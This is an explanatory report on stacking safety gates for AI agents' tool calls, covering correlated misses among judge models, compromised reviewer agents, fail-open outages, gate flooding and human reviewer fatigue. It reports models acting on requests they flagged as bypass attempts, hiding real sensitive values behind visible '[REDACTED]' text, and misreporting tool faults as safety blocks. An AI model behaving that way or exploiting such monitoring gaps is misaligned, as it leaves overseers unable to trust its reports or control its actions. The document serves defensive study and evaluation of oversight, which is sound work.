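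The usual argument for stacking is that miss rates multiply. If one layer misses 10% of harmful calls and another also misses 10%, only 1% should get past both, and a third such layer should reduce this to 0.1%. For n layers:

P_joint = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, work through an example with injected instructions, using illustrative rather than measured rates. The model refuses 60% of the instructions, an input filter catches 70% and an output filter catches 50%, so 40% × 30% × 50% = 6% get through. They also point out that a layer helps only if it checks the content that contains the attack, so an input filter that reads only the user's message does almost nothing to stop an instruction planted in a document.

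Multiplying the layers' miss rates is correct only if the layers fail independently, meaning that one layer missing a call doesn't change the chance that the next layer misses it too. Buying the layers from different companies doesn't guarantee independence.

### Why similar layers miss the same calls

Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, gives the example of an emergency cooling system with two similar pumps, only one of which has to start. If the first pump fails, conditions are probably bad for pumps of that type, so the second is more likely to fail too. Judge models may behave similarly. Suppose the calendar assistant proposes emailing the employee's salary to an address that looks like the payroll provider's. If one judge approves the email, it is probably a hard case for judges in general.

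Eckhardt and Lee (1985) formalised this idea in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. They studied programs that separate teams write to the same specification, but the reasoning also applies to gates. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen layer of a given kind misses the harmful call x. A high θ(x) means that layers of that kind have difficulty catching x.

1. Take one call x and two layers chosen separately. The probability that both miss it is θ(x) × θ(x), or θ(x)².
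2. Calls differ in difficulty, so the joint miss rate is the average of θ(x)² over all harmful calls, written E[θ²].
3. The variance of θ is E[θ²] − (E[θ])². Rearranging gives

P_joint = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is the product of the checks' miss rates. The second is the variance in difficulty, which is never negative, so multiplying the miss rates underestimates the joint miss rate unless every call is equally difficult.

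The error can be large. Suppose each layer misses 2% of the easiest 90% of harmful calls and 80% of the remaining 10%.

Each layer alone: 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 9.8%

Both layers: 0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.80² = 6.4%

If the two layers failed independently, 1.0% of calls would get past both (9.8% × 9.8%). The combined miss rate is higher because 82% of the calls that the first layer misses are hard ones, so the second layer misses about 66% of the calls that reach it, rather than 9.8%.

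The model assumes ideal conditions, in which the teams never communicate and each layer's result on a given call is independent of the other's. Even then, separately developed layers don't fail independently across calls if both struggle with the same ones.

*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes an experiment that supports the theory. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of a program developed separately and ran a million test cases on them. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Even so, groups of three versions that decided by majority were, on average, about ten times as reliable as single versions, though some groups were less reliable than some single versions.

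Eckhardt and Lee's result is an average over layers drawn at random from a population, and an organisation's particular set of layers can differ from that average. The formula explains why independence is a bad default assumption, but the organisation still has to measure its own joint miss rate.

### Layers that find different calls hard

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs that teams develop by deliberately different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, so for methods A and B:

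P_joint = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive when calls that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative when they tend to be easy for the other. The table extends the earlier example by varying the overlap between the two layers' hardest calls. Each layer still misses 80% of its hardest tenth of calls and 2% of the rest.

| Share of all harmful calls that are hard for both layers | Joint miss rate |
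|---|---|
| 10% (the same calls are hard for both) | 6.4% |
| 5% | 3.4% |
| 1% (the overlap expected by chance) | 1.0% |
| 0% | 0.4% |

If the layers' failures never overlap, the stack does better than independent layers would. Littlewood and colleagues call this theoretically possible but see no way to justify assuming it for a real system. They also report a more practical theorem, which shows that an organisation with five layers and three equally good methods should spread the methods as evenly as possible (two, two and one) instead of using one method three times. The theorem applies to stacks in which any one layer can stop a call, but not to majority votes, where three layers using different methods can do worse than three using the same one.

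A rule gate and a judge model may well have different weaknesses. A rule that blocks outside recipients stops the email to the false payroll address even if the address looks plausible. A judge may notice that salary data has no place in a calendar summary, even when the recipient is inside the company. Some calls will still be hard for both, such as a routine-looking email to an approved recipient.

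### A test with one rule layer and four judges

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested the multiplication argument on 1,119 proposed agent actions, including commands that delete data or expose passwords. The correct verdict was "block" for 560 actions, "allow" for 379 and "warn" for 180. Yang measured misses on the "block" actions and false alarms on the "allow" actions, and left out the "warn" actions.

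The rule layer had 174 rules, each a text pattern that software compared with the proposed action. The four judges were GPT-5.5 and three Claude models: Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Every layer could return "allow", "warn", "block" or "review", which sends the action to a person. The human-written descriptions of the actions often named the threat, so Yang hid them from the judges. The Claude judges received the actions in batches of 10, and GPT-5.5 in batches of 90.

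The table shows two of the pairs, with "review" counted as a catch.

| Pair | Each layer alone misses | Both should miss, if independent | Both actually miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Opus | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) |
| Rule layer and Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) |

Opus alone missed 59 harmful actions. Adding Haiku reduced this to 29, which is a useful improvement but still far more than the six or so expected if the two checks failed independently. Adding the rule layer reduced it to seven, even though the rule layer was slightly less accurate than Haiku.

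Yang converts these results into a number of equivalent layers, meaning how many independent layers would produce the observed joint miss rate:

n = ln(P_joint) / ln(g)

Here g is the geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates, which for two layers is √(p₁ × p₂). For Haiku and Opus, g is 10.54%:

n = ln(0.0518) / ln(0.1054) = 1.32

For the rule layer and Opus, g is 11.88%:

n = ln(0.0125) / ln(0.1188) = 2.06

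Two independent layers would score exactly 2. The two judges together were therefore equivalent to about one and a third independent layers, and the rule layer and the judge together to about two. The invented example with easy and hard calls scores 1.18.

The lowest possible score is 1 only when the two layers have equal miss rates. If one layer is much more accurate, the pair scores above 1 even when the other layer misses everything it misses. Yang therefore reports the lowest possible score with each actual score. It is 1.00 for the two judges and 1.06 for the rule layer and Opus, so it hardly affects this comparison.

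The same pattern appeared in the other pairs. When "review" was counted as a miss, every pair of judges scored between 1.22 and 1.44, while the rule layer paired with any one judge scored between 1.86 and 2.09. All four judges together scored 1.65, which makes them equivalent to fewer than two independent layers.

### Judges from different companies

Using another company's model didn't help much. Yang added a DeepSeek judge on two of the three sets of actions. Its pairs with the other judges scored between 1.26 and 1.34, about the same as pairs of Claude models. GPT-5.5's pairs scored slightly higher, but Yang had no record of that model's exact version or settings and doesn't treat the difference as reliable.

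Research on judges in other tasks points the same way. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine judges provided only as much information as 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independence would predict fewer than one. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth 3.51, and changing the model family or prompt style didn't remove the shared errors. Both figures use a different measure from Yang's, which counts votes instead of joint misses:

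n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

Here k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. The figures therefore can't be compared directly with Yang's 1.65, but they make it less likely that his result is specific to the judges he used.

It isn't clear why judges share so many misses. Yang estimated how much of the excess came from some actions being hard for every layer, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. His estimates ranged from 32% to 62%, depending on how he measured difficulty and scored "review". The rest could come from similar training, or from difficulty that his measure didn't capture. Darapaneni and colleagues suggest that two layers may also share misses because there is a language neither can read. For example, if neither can read Telugu in Latin script, a planted instruction written that way may get past both.

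### A better layer can add nothing

Suppliers usually advertise how accurate a gate is by itself, but an organisation that already has other gates needs to know how many of their misses the new one would catch. Yang measured this by adding layers to a stack of three judges. The totals combine the results for all four ways of choosing three judges from four, so one action can count more than once. The table counts "review" as a miss.

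| Layer added to three judges | Miss rate alone | Extra catches, summed over four stacks |
|---|---|---|
| Rule layer | 13.9% | 86 |
| Rule layer plus a pack of cloud rules | 11.1% | 86 |
| Fourth judge | 13.3% on average | 22 |
| Simple blocklist of 50 patterns | 85.7% | 9 |

The cloud rules reduced the rule layer's miss rate by a fifth, but the full stack caught no more harmful actions with them than without them. Nearly all their new catches were in one set of actions, and all four judges had already caught every one of those. The blocklist missed most harmful actions but caught a few that the judges had let through.

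This result shows that a layer's own accuracy can be a misleading guide to its value. It comes from only one rule pack, with fewer than 20 new catches, so it doesn't show that extra rules are usually redundant. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* considers a similar trade-off for programs, where debugging makes each version more reliable but may also make the versions less diverse.

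Before an organisation buys a new gate, it can run the gate on harmful calls that its current stack missed in testing and count how many it catches. This count is probably more informative than any accuracy figure in the sales material.

### Independence is not competence

Yang's count measures how little the layers' misses overlap, but not how many harmful actions each layer stops. This is a weakness because a layer that approved or blocked actions by coin toss would fail independently of every other layer and still be a poor safety check.

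The rule layer missed 46 of the 87 harmful actions (52.9%) in the set that its rules didn't target, compared with about 6% in each of the other two sets. The untargeted set included actions on cloud identity, deployment pipelines and databases. The rules missed these actions because the work was unfamiliar, and no attacker was trying to get around them.

Adding a weak independent layer may be no better than adding a strong one that shares the first layer's weaknesses. If a judge misses 10.5% of harmful calls and an independent rule layer misses 52.9%, 5.6% get past both. The two overlapping judges in Yang's test let through 5.2%.

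On one familiar set, stacks that combined rules with a judge did significantly better than pairs of judges in all 12 comparisons, with "review" counted as a miss. On the unfamiliar set, the results favoured the stacks with rules in only one of 12. An organisation should be cautious about replacing a second judge with a rule gate until it has rules written for the work its agents do.

### What counts as a catch

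A verdict of "review" refers an action to a person instead of allowing it or blocking it for good. Whether it should count as a catch depends on what that person does, which Yang's study didn't test. He therefore scored everything twice, once counting "review" as a catch and once not.

Whether to count requests for review as catches mattered most for GPT-5.5, which asked for review on 47 of the 560 harmful actions. It missed 1.4% of harmful actions if those requests counted, which made it easily the most accurate judge, and 9.8% if they didn't, which was similar to the other judges. Adding it to the three Claude judges also appeared to catch 21 more harmful actions, but eight of those catches were requests for review.

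Yang says the scoring reversed five conclusions, which is too strong for some of them, since in one case a gap between vendors only halved. All the changes favoured the judge that passed the most decisions to a person, so anyone comparing gates should ask how the test scored referrals. The main result held under both methods. With "review" counted as a catch, pairs of judges scored between 1.21 and 1.57, and pairs with the rule layer scored between 1.80 and 2.13.

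### How far to trust the result

Yang detected no association between the failures of rules and judges, but his data don't establish that they fail independently. The rule layer and Opus had only seven joint misses, which is consistent with a true joint-miss rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 2.6%. Yang also formally tested whether any remaining association was small enough to ignore, using limits he had set before collecting the new judges' verdicts, and none of the four rule pairs passed.

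The actions were also fixed in advance, so nobody adapted them to the gates. Adaptive attackers have defeated many published defences, and a score near 2 on ordinary test cases offers little assurance against an attacker looking for calls that both layers miss.

The test presented each action separately, without the user's request or the agent's earlier steps. It therefore doesn't cover mistakes like the email to the wrong Maria, or harmless-looking calls that add up to a leak. It also doesn't test the judges' main task, which is comparing a call with the request. Judges that can read the request might miss fewer of the same cases, or they might all accept the same weak evidence of consent.

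Another concern is that Yang developed AgentTrust, the software that contains the rule layer, and all three sets of actions came from that project. The project team had used one set to tune the rules. While writing another set, the team added a rule whenever an action exposed a gap and kept that action in the set. This probably makes the rule layer look more accurate than it would be elsewhere.

Yang also ran the layers on 558 risky command scripts from another team, and every layer missed most of them. The rule pairs scored a little less than halfway from complete overlap to independence, while the judge pairs stayed close to complete overlap. Adding rules still gave more independent protection than adding another judge, but the combined miss rate was no longer close to the product of the individual miss rates.

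When the judges changed, the general pattern was more stable than their individual error rates. Yang collected verdicts again from what he had recorded as the same version of Sonnet, and its false alarms rose from 6 to 76 out of 379 legitimate actions. In the main test, the provider also answered 50 of the 112 batches of Opus requests with an older model than the one he requested, usually without any other sign of the switch. An organisation that measures its stack should record which model answered each call, because otherwise it may measure a different stack from the one it chose.

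Research on jailbreaks, which are prompts that lead a model to produce content it should refuse, also gives reason for caution about treating stacked checks as independent. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested seven safeguards against jailbreaks. They ran the same attack twice against a model with no safeguards and found a correlation of 0.62 between the harmful requests that succeeded in each run. No pair of safeguards had a measurably higher correlation. Much of the overlap between two safeguards' failures may therefore come from some requests being easier to attack, whatever the safeguards are. The attack method also mattered, as the strongest safeguard let through 3% of attacks of one kind but 19% of another.

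### False alarms add up

Every extra layer gives a harmful call another chance of being stopped, but it does the same to a legitimate call. If any layer can stop a call and false alarms are independent, the false alarm rate for the whole stack is

F = 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₙ)

In the next table, each layer misses 9.8% of harmful calls, as in the earlier example, and is also assumed to stop 3% of legitimate ones.

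| Number of layers | Joint miss rate if independent | Joint miss rate if the same calls are hard for all | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.8% | 9.8% | 3.0% |
| 2 | 1.0% | 6.4% | 5.9% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.1% | 8.7% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 4.1% | 11.5% |

If the same calls are hard for every layer to classify, the fourth layer stops only another 1% of harmful calls but nearly another 3% of legitimate ones. This is a poor trade-off for most organisations, because their agents make far more legitimate calls than harmful ones.

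Overlap between layers reduces the total number of false alarms, though, because a legitimate call stopped by both layers is still only one blocked call. Yang's rule layer and DeepSeek judge each stopped 17 of 246 legitimate actions. Both stopped the same six, which were harmless commands that looked like data theft or probing. Together they therefore stopped 28 actions, compared with about 33 expected if the layers were independent.

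Real stacks can also do worse than the formula predicts. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured their safeguards one at a time and predicted that the full stack would refuse 60% of harmless prompts, but it refused 83%, possibly because some safeguards alter the prompt before the next one receives it. A layer can therefore behave differently in a stack than it does alone.

These calculations apply when any layer can stop a call. A cascade like Ge's or Anthropic's has the opposite effect, reducing false alarms and increasing misses. An organisation should decide which kind of error it can better tolerate before choosing how to combine the verdicts.

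### A replication that could settle the question

The most useful next study would come from a team that built neither the rules nor the test cases. It should test rule gates that check typed arguments and provenance labels, because Yang tested only text patterns. The judges should see the user's request and the earlier calls, as they would in many real systems. Some tasks should spread the harm over several calls, and some should come from a field nobody has tuned the rules for.

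The study would also have to be much larger. If the rule layer and Opus failed independently, an average of about eight in 560 harmful actions would get past both, which is too few for a precise estimate. With 5,600 harmful actions, the average would be about 79.

Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three measurements that researchers often confuse:

- whether an attacker can achieve the same harmful goal against each layer when free to tailor a separate attack to each one;
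- whether the layers miss the same call when all of them see exactly that call;
- how often an attacker succeeds against the complete stack.

None of these measurements reliably predicts the others. Yang took the second, which the multiplication argument depends on, but the third reflects the conditions an organisation faces under attack. A replication should therefore take both. It should also report how many extra catches and false alarms each added layer produces, with referrals to a person scored both ways.

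If the joint miss rate of a rule gate and a judge were still close to the product of their separate rates in an unfamiliar field and against an adaptive attacker, organisations would have good reason to choose that combination over two judges. If the joint rate were instead close to that of the better layer alone, mixing the two kinds of gate would add little, and money would probably be better spent on limiting the damage from missed calls. If judges shared fewer misses once they could read the user's request, Yang's low scores for pairs of judges would partly reflect how little he let them see.

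## What happens when one layer is weak, missing or overloaded

Besides correlated misses, a stack of checks can fail in a working system because some calls skip a layer, arrive while a layer is down, or wait for a reviewer who already has 200 other requests to read. A joint miss rate doesn't capture these problems because it describes only calls that every layer examined.

### Five ways a layer can let a stack down

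Each kind of failure needs a different backup, and the backup helps only if it doesn't share the part that failed.

| How the layer fails | Example | What can compensate | What the backup must not share |
|---|---|---|---|
| It misses many harmful calls | A judge approves a malicious plugin because most of the call fits the task | A rule gate on recipients, or a narrow credential | The model, or the text that misled it |
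| It is absent on some route | A sub-agent's code contacts the mail server directly | A network limit, or a check inside the mail service | The credential, since the service should accept only the gateway's |
| It stops answering | The company that runs the judge model has an outage | A rule gate on the organisation's own machines | The model, its provider or its network connection |
| It relies on an earlier layer's verdict | A payment tool runs anything a reviewing agent has approved | A policy check that works from the call itself | The signing key, or a policy file that the reviewing agent can edit |
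| It passes the decision to a person who can't keep up | A manager approves requests without reading them | A fixed spending limit, or a delay before the action takes effect | The manager's approval, or a log that the agent can edit |

Parts shared between layers are easy to overlook. If a gateway and a mail service read the same policy file, one bad edit can make both allow actions they should block. If they write to the same log and an attacker can change it, reviewers can't use either one's records to find gaps in the other's.

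Weak checks seem to be common. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 496 places where 40 open-source agent systems call a language model. Programs ran checks before and after the call in 82% of these places, but only 5.3% enforced everything the researchers thought necessary. The 5.3% depends partly on the judgement of language models, which worked out the checks each place needed, though human reviewers checked each step. One coding agent, Codewhale, ran any reply containing a certain kind of code block without approval or a sandbox, although its documentation called the feature "sandboxed".

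A layer can also rely on a later one. In an example from *Mind the GAP* (2026), a model recognised a request as an attempt to bypass its safety guidelines but made the tool call anyway, reasoning that the access controls would decide whether the user had permission. If whoever set up those controls assumed the model would refuse such requests, nothing stops the call.

### A compromised reviewer in a four-agent pipeline

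Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026), in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, tested what happens when an agent that reviews actions is itself compromised. Their pipeline has four agents:

1. The Supervisor, which is ordinary code with no model, passes each task to the other agents in a fixed order.
2. The Researcher retrieves documents and summarises them.
3. The Validator reads the summary and decides whether to approve the action.
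4. The Executor carries out approved actions.

In the defended version, the Executor makes two checks before it acts. It first requires a single-use token with a valid signature, limited to this task. It then queries a "policy oracle", a separate program that determines whether the policy permits the action from the action itself and the resources involved, without relying on the Validator's verdict.

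The Executor's tools ran in a sandbox and worked on a database built from the headers of 1,000 Enron emails. This let the researchers record actual changes to data, not just what the agents said they would do. They used 60 tasks, 36 safe and 24 unsafe, and ran each condition three times with different random seeds, for 180 trials. The Researcher and Validator used the same Gemma 4 model.

One test attack, "memory poisoning", replaced the Validator with a routine that forged an approval without reviewing anything. The routine had the secret signing key, so it could produce a valid token. In the other test attack, "agent hijacking", the Researcher retrieved a document that falsely claimed somebody had already approved the action, and the real Validator read a summary of it.

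| Attack | Executor's checks | Unsafe tasks carried out | Safe tasks blocked | Unsafe tasks where the attack defeated the review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory poisoning | Off | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Memory poisoning | On | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Agent hijacking | Off | 0% | 59.3% | 0% |
| Agent hijacking | On | 0% | 49.1% | 0% |

With the checks on, the compromised Validator still skipped every review, but the Executor carried out none of the unsafe actions. The last column shows 100% because the researchers replaced the Validator themselves. The experiment measures what happens after an attacker takes over a reviewing agent, not how easily an attacker could do so.

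The hijacking attack failed even without the Executor's checks, because the false approval made the Validator reject more tasks, including about half of the safe ones. The small improvement with the checks on is probably due to chance, since the checks can only stop actions and can't reverse the Validator's rejection of a task.

In the next test, an attacker with the signing key used memory poisoning while either the token check or the policy check was removed. With only the token check, the results were the same as with no checks, because the attacker could sign a token. The policy check alone gave the same results as both checks together.

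This ablation, a test that removes parts of a system to see what each contributes, used one seed with 60 trials per condition. More seeds would probably change little, because the forged approval and both checks are ordinary code. Testing a wider range of tasks and attackers would be more informative. In particular, the researchers didn't test an attacker without the key, against whom the token should be useful.

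The main policy copied the labels that the researchers used to score the tasks, so its 0% rate of unsafe actions shows only that the Executor enforced the policy. Safin and colleagues therefore wrote a second policy without reference to the labels, listing the resources each type of action could use. This policy also let no unsafe actions through. But the same team wrote both policies and the tasks, and a policy for a real company would have more gaps.

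In a last variation, the researchers added an Observer, another call to the same model, which removed claims of prior approval before the Validator read the summary. The share of safe tasks blocked fell from 49.1% to 7.4%. But the Validator, which had approved no unsafe tasks before, now approved 4.2% of them, or about three of 72. Making the Validator less strict was safe here only because the policy check didn't depend on it and stopped all of these tasks.

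The fake approvals were blatant, and the Observer would probably do worse against subtle ones. The policy check doesn't have this weakness because it never reads the retrieved text, but it would allow any harmful action that the policy permits.

### Failing open and failing closed

When a gate gives no answer, the system can let the tool call continue (fail open), stop it (fail closed), or send it to a person.

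*Governed MCP* (2026) describes a gateway that uses a language model to check every tool call. The gateway fails closed, so if the model is unavailable, it denies all calls by all agents until the model recovers. This is safe but disruptive, and it only protects against missing answers. If the model returns a confident wrong answer, a harmful call can still get through.

*AuthGuard-R* (2026) suggests a compromise for robots, in which the gate fails closed for ordinary actions but still allows a few emergency actions authorised in advance, such as stopping or asking a person for help. An office assistant could similarly keep saving drafts during an outage but not send them. The organisation should choose these actions beforehand, because staff trying to restore a service are likely to allow too much.

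Every program that handles the verdict has to fail closed. Suppose a policy checker returns "allow" when its call to the judge model fails. A later gate that blocks actions when the verdict is missing won't stop this one, because it has received what looks like an ordinary approval. Checkers should therefore return "unavailable" as a separate outcome when such a call fails.

### A judge that is down 5% of the time

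In Yang's test, the rule layer alone missed 13.4% of harmful actions, and the rule layer and the Opus judge together missed 1.3%. Suppose the judge is down 5% of the time, and harmful calls are equally likely at any moment. If the rule layer runs alone during those outages, the system would miss about 1.9% of harmful actions overall.

If the judge fails open, the rule gate decides alone during the outage:

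0.95 × 1.3% + 0.05 × 13.4% = 1.24% + 0.67% = 1.9%

With an outage 5% of the time, about 19 of every 1,000 harmful calls get through instead of 13. About seven of those 19, just over a third, get through during the outage.

If the judge fails closed, no harmful call gets through during the outage, and the average miss rate is 0.95 × 1.3%, or about 1.2%. But the agents also can't make legitimate calls that need the judge, so an organisation whose agents make 10,000 legitimate calls a day would have about 500 of them delayed or lost.

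On these averages, failing open looks tolerable, because an organisation might reasonably accept seven more misses per 1,000 harmful calls to avoid stopping 5% of its work.

### Why the average misleads when attackers can wait

The average applies only if attackers don't know when the judge is down. An attacker who does know can wait for an outage, when the miss rate is 13.4%, about ten times the usual rate. Finding out may not be hard, since many companies publish their outages, and an agent's error messages may show that a check timed out.

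Repeated attempts make it more likely that a harmful call gets through. If an attacker tries 20 different harmful calls, and each has the same independent chance p of getting through (the miss rate), the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)²⁰.

| Miss rate used | Chance that at least one of 20 calls gets through |
|---|---|
| 1.3%, with the judge working | 23% |
| 1.9%, the average | 32% |
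| 13.4%, with the judge down | 94% |

Even 94% may be too low. Yang points out that an attacker who knows the rules can write an action that none of them matches, and if the judge is down, one such action is enough for the attack to succeed.

An attacker may also be able to cause the outage. Surapani and colleagues warn that somebody could flood a gate with borderline calls, which take the longest to evaluate. The gateway in *Governed MCP* handles at most about 2.8 calls a second with one of its models. If a hijacked agent sent it ten calls a second, 432 calls would be waiting after a minute, and a new call would wait more than two and a half minutes. By then, a gate that fails open after a 30-second timeout would be letting calls through unchecked.

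If an attacker overloads the judge, failing open lets unchecked calls through, while failing closed stops everyone's work. Limiting how many calls each agent can send to the judge would help with both problems, because a hijacked agent would use up only its own allowance and not the whole gate's. For payments, deletions and messages to outsiders, failing closed seems clearly better. Failing open is easier to defend for calls that can neither reveal data nor change anything important.

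### How well people review agents' actions

Many stacks send uncertain tool calls to a person, who becomes another layer with their own miss rate. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* measured that rate in 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of these, such as reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for.

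People who had to approve every action blocked the seven excessive actions 59.6% of the time, so they let them through about 40% of the time. In another group, a model handled some actions and referred the rest to people. It referred all seven excessive actions, but people approved them 46% of the time. A test that counted referrals as catches would have given that model a miss rate of 0%.

Fewer prompts didn't make people more careful. A third group set standing rules, such as "never" for deletions or "ask" for spending. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, but approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because people in this group saw a prompt only if their own rule called for one. Some of the actions were mild, such as buying $12 of travel insurance, and participants may have been happy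 to allow them, but a human check still shouldn't be treated as equivalent to a block.

There is also some evidence that reviewers become less careful with practice. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 11,429 reviews of code changes that AI agents had proposed. Among 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten changes, the average approval rate rose from 30.5% in their earlier reviews to 36.6% in their later ones. Comments on the code fell by 22% between reviewers' earliest and latest reviews, and the people whose approval rates rose most also tended to have the largest drops in comments.

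Better code could explain some of this, since the agents received updates during the study. Yu and colleagues didn't measure code quality directly and don't claim to have established the cause. However, the size of the proposed changes stayed about the same, and approval of human-written changes fell over the same period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient overall. The drop in comments makes habit a plausible explanation. But the result comes from code review, and people who approve individual tool calls may behave differently.

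*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a need to keep moving instead of growing trust. Researchers who rely only on interviews or surveys might mistake it for confidence in the agent. However, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often, so experience doesn't only reduce attention.

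### What a reviewer should see

Some bad approvals happen because the prompt gives the user too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to the problem in 105 of 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt lacked the information needed for a sensible decision. For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code is in the script. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show only a raw command like this on a single line.

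A good prompt for the planted email would look something like this:

- Action: send one email containing your salary to an address outside the company.
- Your request: summarise this week's meetings.
- Source of the instruction: an invitation from an outside sender.
- Can it be undone? No.
- Options: deny, edit, approve once, or stop all attempts to share salary data.

The first three lines follow Surapani and colleagues' advice. The last two draw on *Let the Agent Do It?*, which recommends showing whether an action is reversible. The paper also points out that agents look for another route after a refusal, so users need a way to reject the goal as well as the particular step. Trusted software should write the prompt from the call and the provenance labels, because a hijacked agent could describe the email as a routine update.

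### How many calls a person can review

Even a good prompt takes time to read. In the 113-person study, people who reviewed every action spent an average of about eight seconds on each, which would allow one person to review about 450 an hour, but they let 40% of the excessive actions through.

Suppose a careful check takes three minutes and a reviewer has six hours a day for checks, enough for 120. If an organisation's agents make 10,000 tool calls a day and its gates refer 2% of them to the reviewer, 200 requests arrive each day and the backlog grows by 80. After a five-day week, 400 requests are waiting. To keep up with new requests, the reviewer would have to cut each check to 108 seconds.

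This makes a person a poor backup for a failed judge. If the judge were down 5% of the time and the system sent those calls to the same reviewer, that person would get another 500 requests a day. An attacker could also fill the queue with plausible requests and hide a harmful one among them.

The system should therefore refuse queued requests that nobody answers in time and limit how many each agent can make. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and checking long runs of approvals. An organisation could also directly measure how often reviewers miss bad requests by planting harmless test requests that they ought to refuse.

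### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Human oversight will be a legal duty for some systems. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to monitor a high-risk system, intervene in its operation and interrupt it. Surapani and colleagues seem right to argue that a consent screen at the start of a task doesn't meet this requirement, because the user must be able to stop the agent while it is working.

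These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amending law moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

Many office agents will probably fall outside Article 14. Even in an Annex III field, the Act exempts systems that do only narrow procedural or preparatory work and don't materially influence a decision, unless they profile people. A calendar assistant is unlikely to be high-risk, but an agent that ranks job applicants probably is. An employer couldn't safely rely on a recruiter who approves 200 rankings a day without reading them, since the recruiter has the power to intervene but no realistic chance to use it.

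### Testing a stack by removing one layer at a time

An organisation can find out which layers it really depends on by disabling them in a test system with invented data:

1. Run a fixed set of harmful and legitimate calls through the full stack.
2. Turn off one layer, run the same calls again, then restore it and move on to the next.
3. Make each layer fail in other ways, by approving everything, timing out, or referring everything to a person.
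4. Remove layers in groups, because two layers that cover for each other will both look unnecessary when removed alone.

For each run, testers should count the harmful actions that took effect, the legitimate tasks completed and the referrals, and measure the delay. They should cause real faults where they can. For example, blocking the connection to the judge's provider may reveal that a supposedly separate check uses the same connection.

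Yang's published counts show what such a test can reveal. The table gives the misses among 560 harmful actions, with referrals counted as misses.

| Layers in use | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|
| Rule layer and four judges | 2 |
| One judge removed | 3 on average |
| Rule layer removed | 19 |
| All four judges removed | 78 |

Removing all four judges makes a large difference, but removing just one hardly matters because the judges largely duplicate one another. The smallest counts are too low to give precise rates, but the difference between 3 and 78 is far too large to be due to chance.

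The results of removing a layer also depend on the attacker used in the test. For example, removing the token check because of Safin and colleagues' ablation might open the system to attackers who don't have the signing key. Testers should therefore repeat the removals with attackers who have different kinds of access.

Organisations should repeat guardrail tests whenever the agent's model changes. *NRT-Bench* (2026) tested agents that operate a simulated control room. In one setting, a full set of guardrails cut the attack success rate by 16.7 percentage points when the agents used GPT-5.4 mini but raised it by 9.8 points when they used Claude Haiku 4.5. The suggested explanation is that Haiku more often wrote harmful steps as ordinary prose, which the guardrails didn't classify.

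### What the logs must record

A log that contains only "allowed" or "denied" can't reveal why a layer failed. Investigators need a different record for each kind of failure.

| Failure | What to record |
|---|---|
| Missed call | The exact call, each layer's verdict, the rule or model version behind it, and the action's actual effect |
| Unchecked route | The service's own list of calls, with an identifier that matches the gate's record |
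| No answer | Timeouts, errors, skipped checks and whether the gate failed open or closed |
| Reliance on an earlier verdict | The facts that each layer checked for itself and the verdicts it received from others |
| Overloaded reviewer | What the person saw, how long they took, their decision and the length of the queue |

Besides the details in their calendar trace, Surapani and colleagues would record the user's task, the chain of agents that passed on authority and the scope at the time of the call. Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime.

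An agent's own explanation of a failure is no substitute for system records. *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (2026) studied agents whose tools had failed and returned neither data nor an error message. In 56.6% of cases, the agents reported that there was no data and didn't mention a possible fault. When the system prompt stressed safety, they blamed a safety restriction in about 4% of cases. An operator who read only the agent's explanation in those cases might think a guardrail was working when a tool was broken.

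*Mind the GAP* describes a similar problem with sensitive data. Some models wrote "[REDACTED]" in their visible text but put the real values, such as social security numbers, in the tool call. The gate should therefore log the call the tool received, not the agent's description of it. It can encrypt the sensitive values so that the log doesn't expose them too.

The gate and the services should keep these records separately, and agents shouldn't be able to change or delete any of them. Staff can then regularly compare the gate's records with the services' records. If the mail server sent an email for an agent and the gate has no record of it, the email took a route that the gate doesn't cover.
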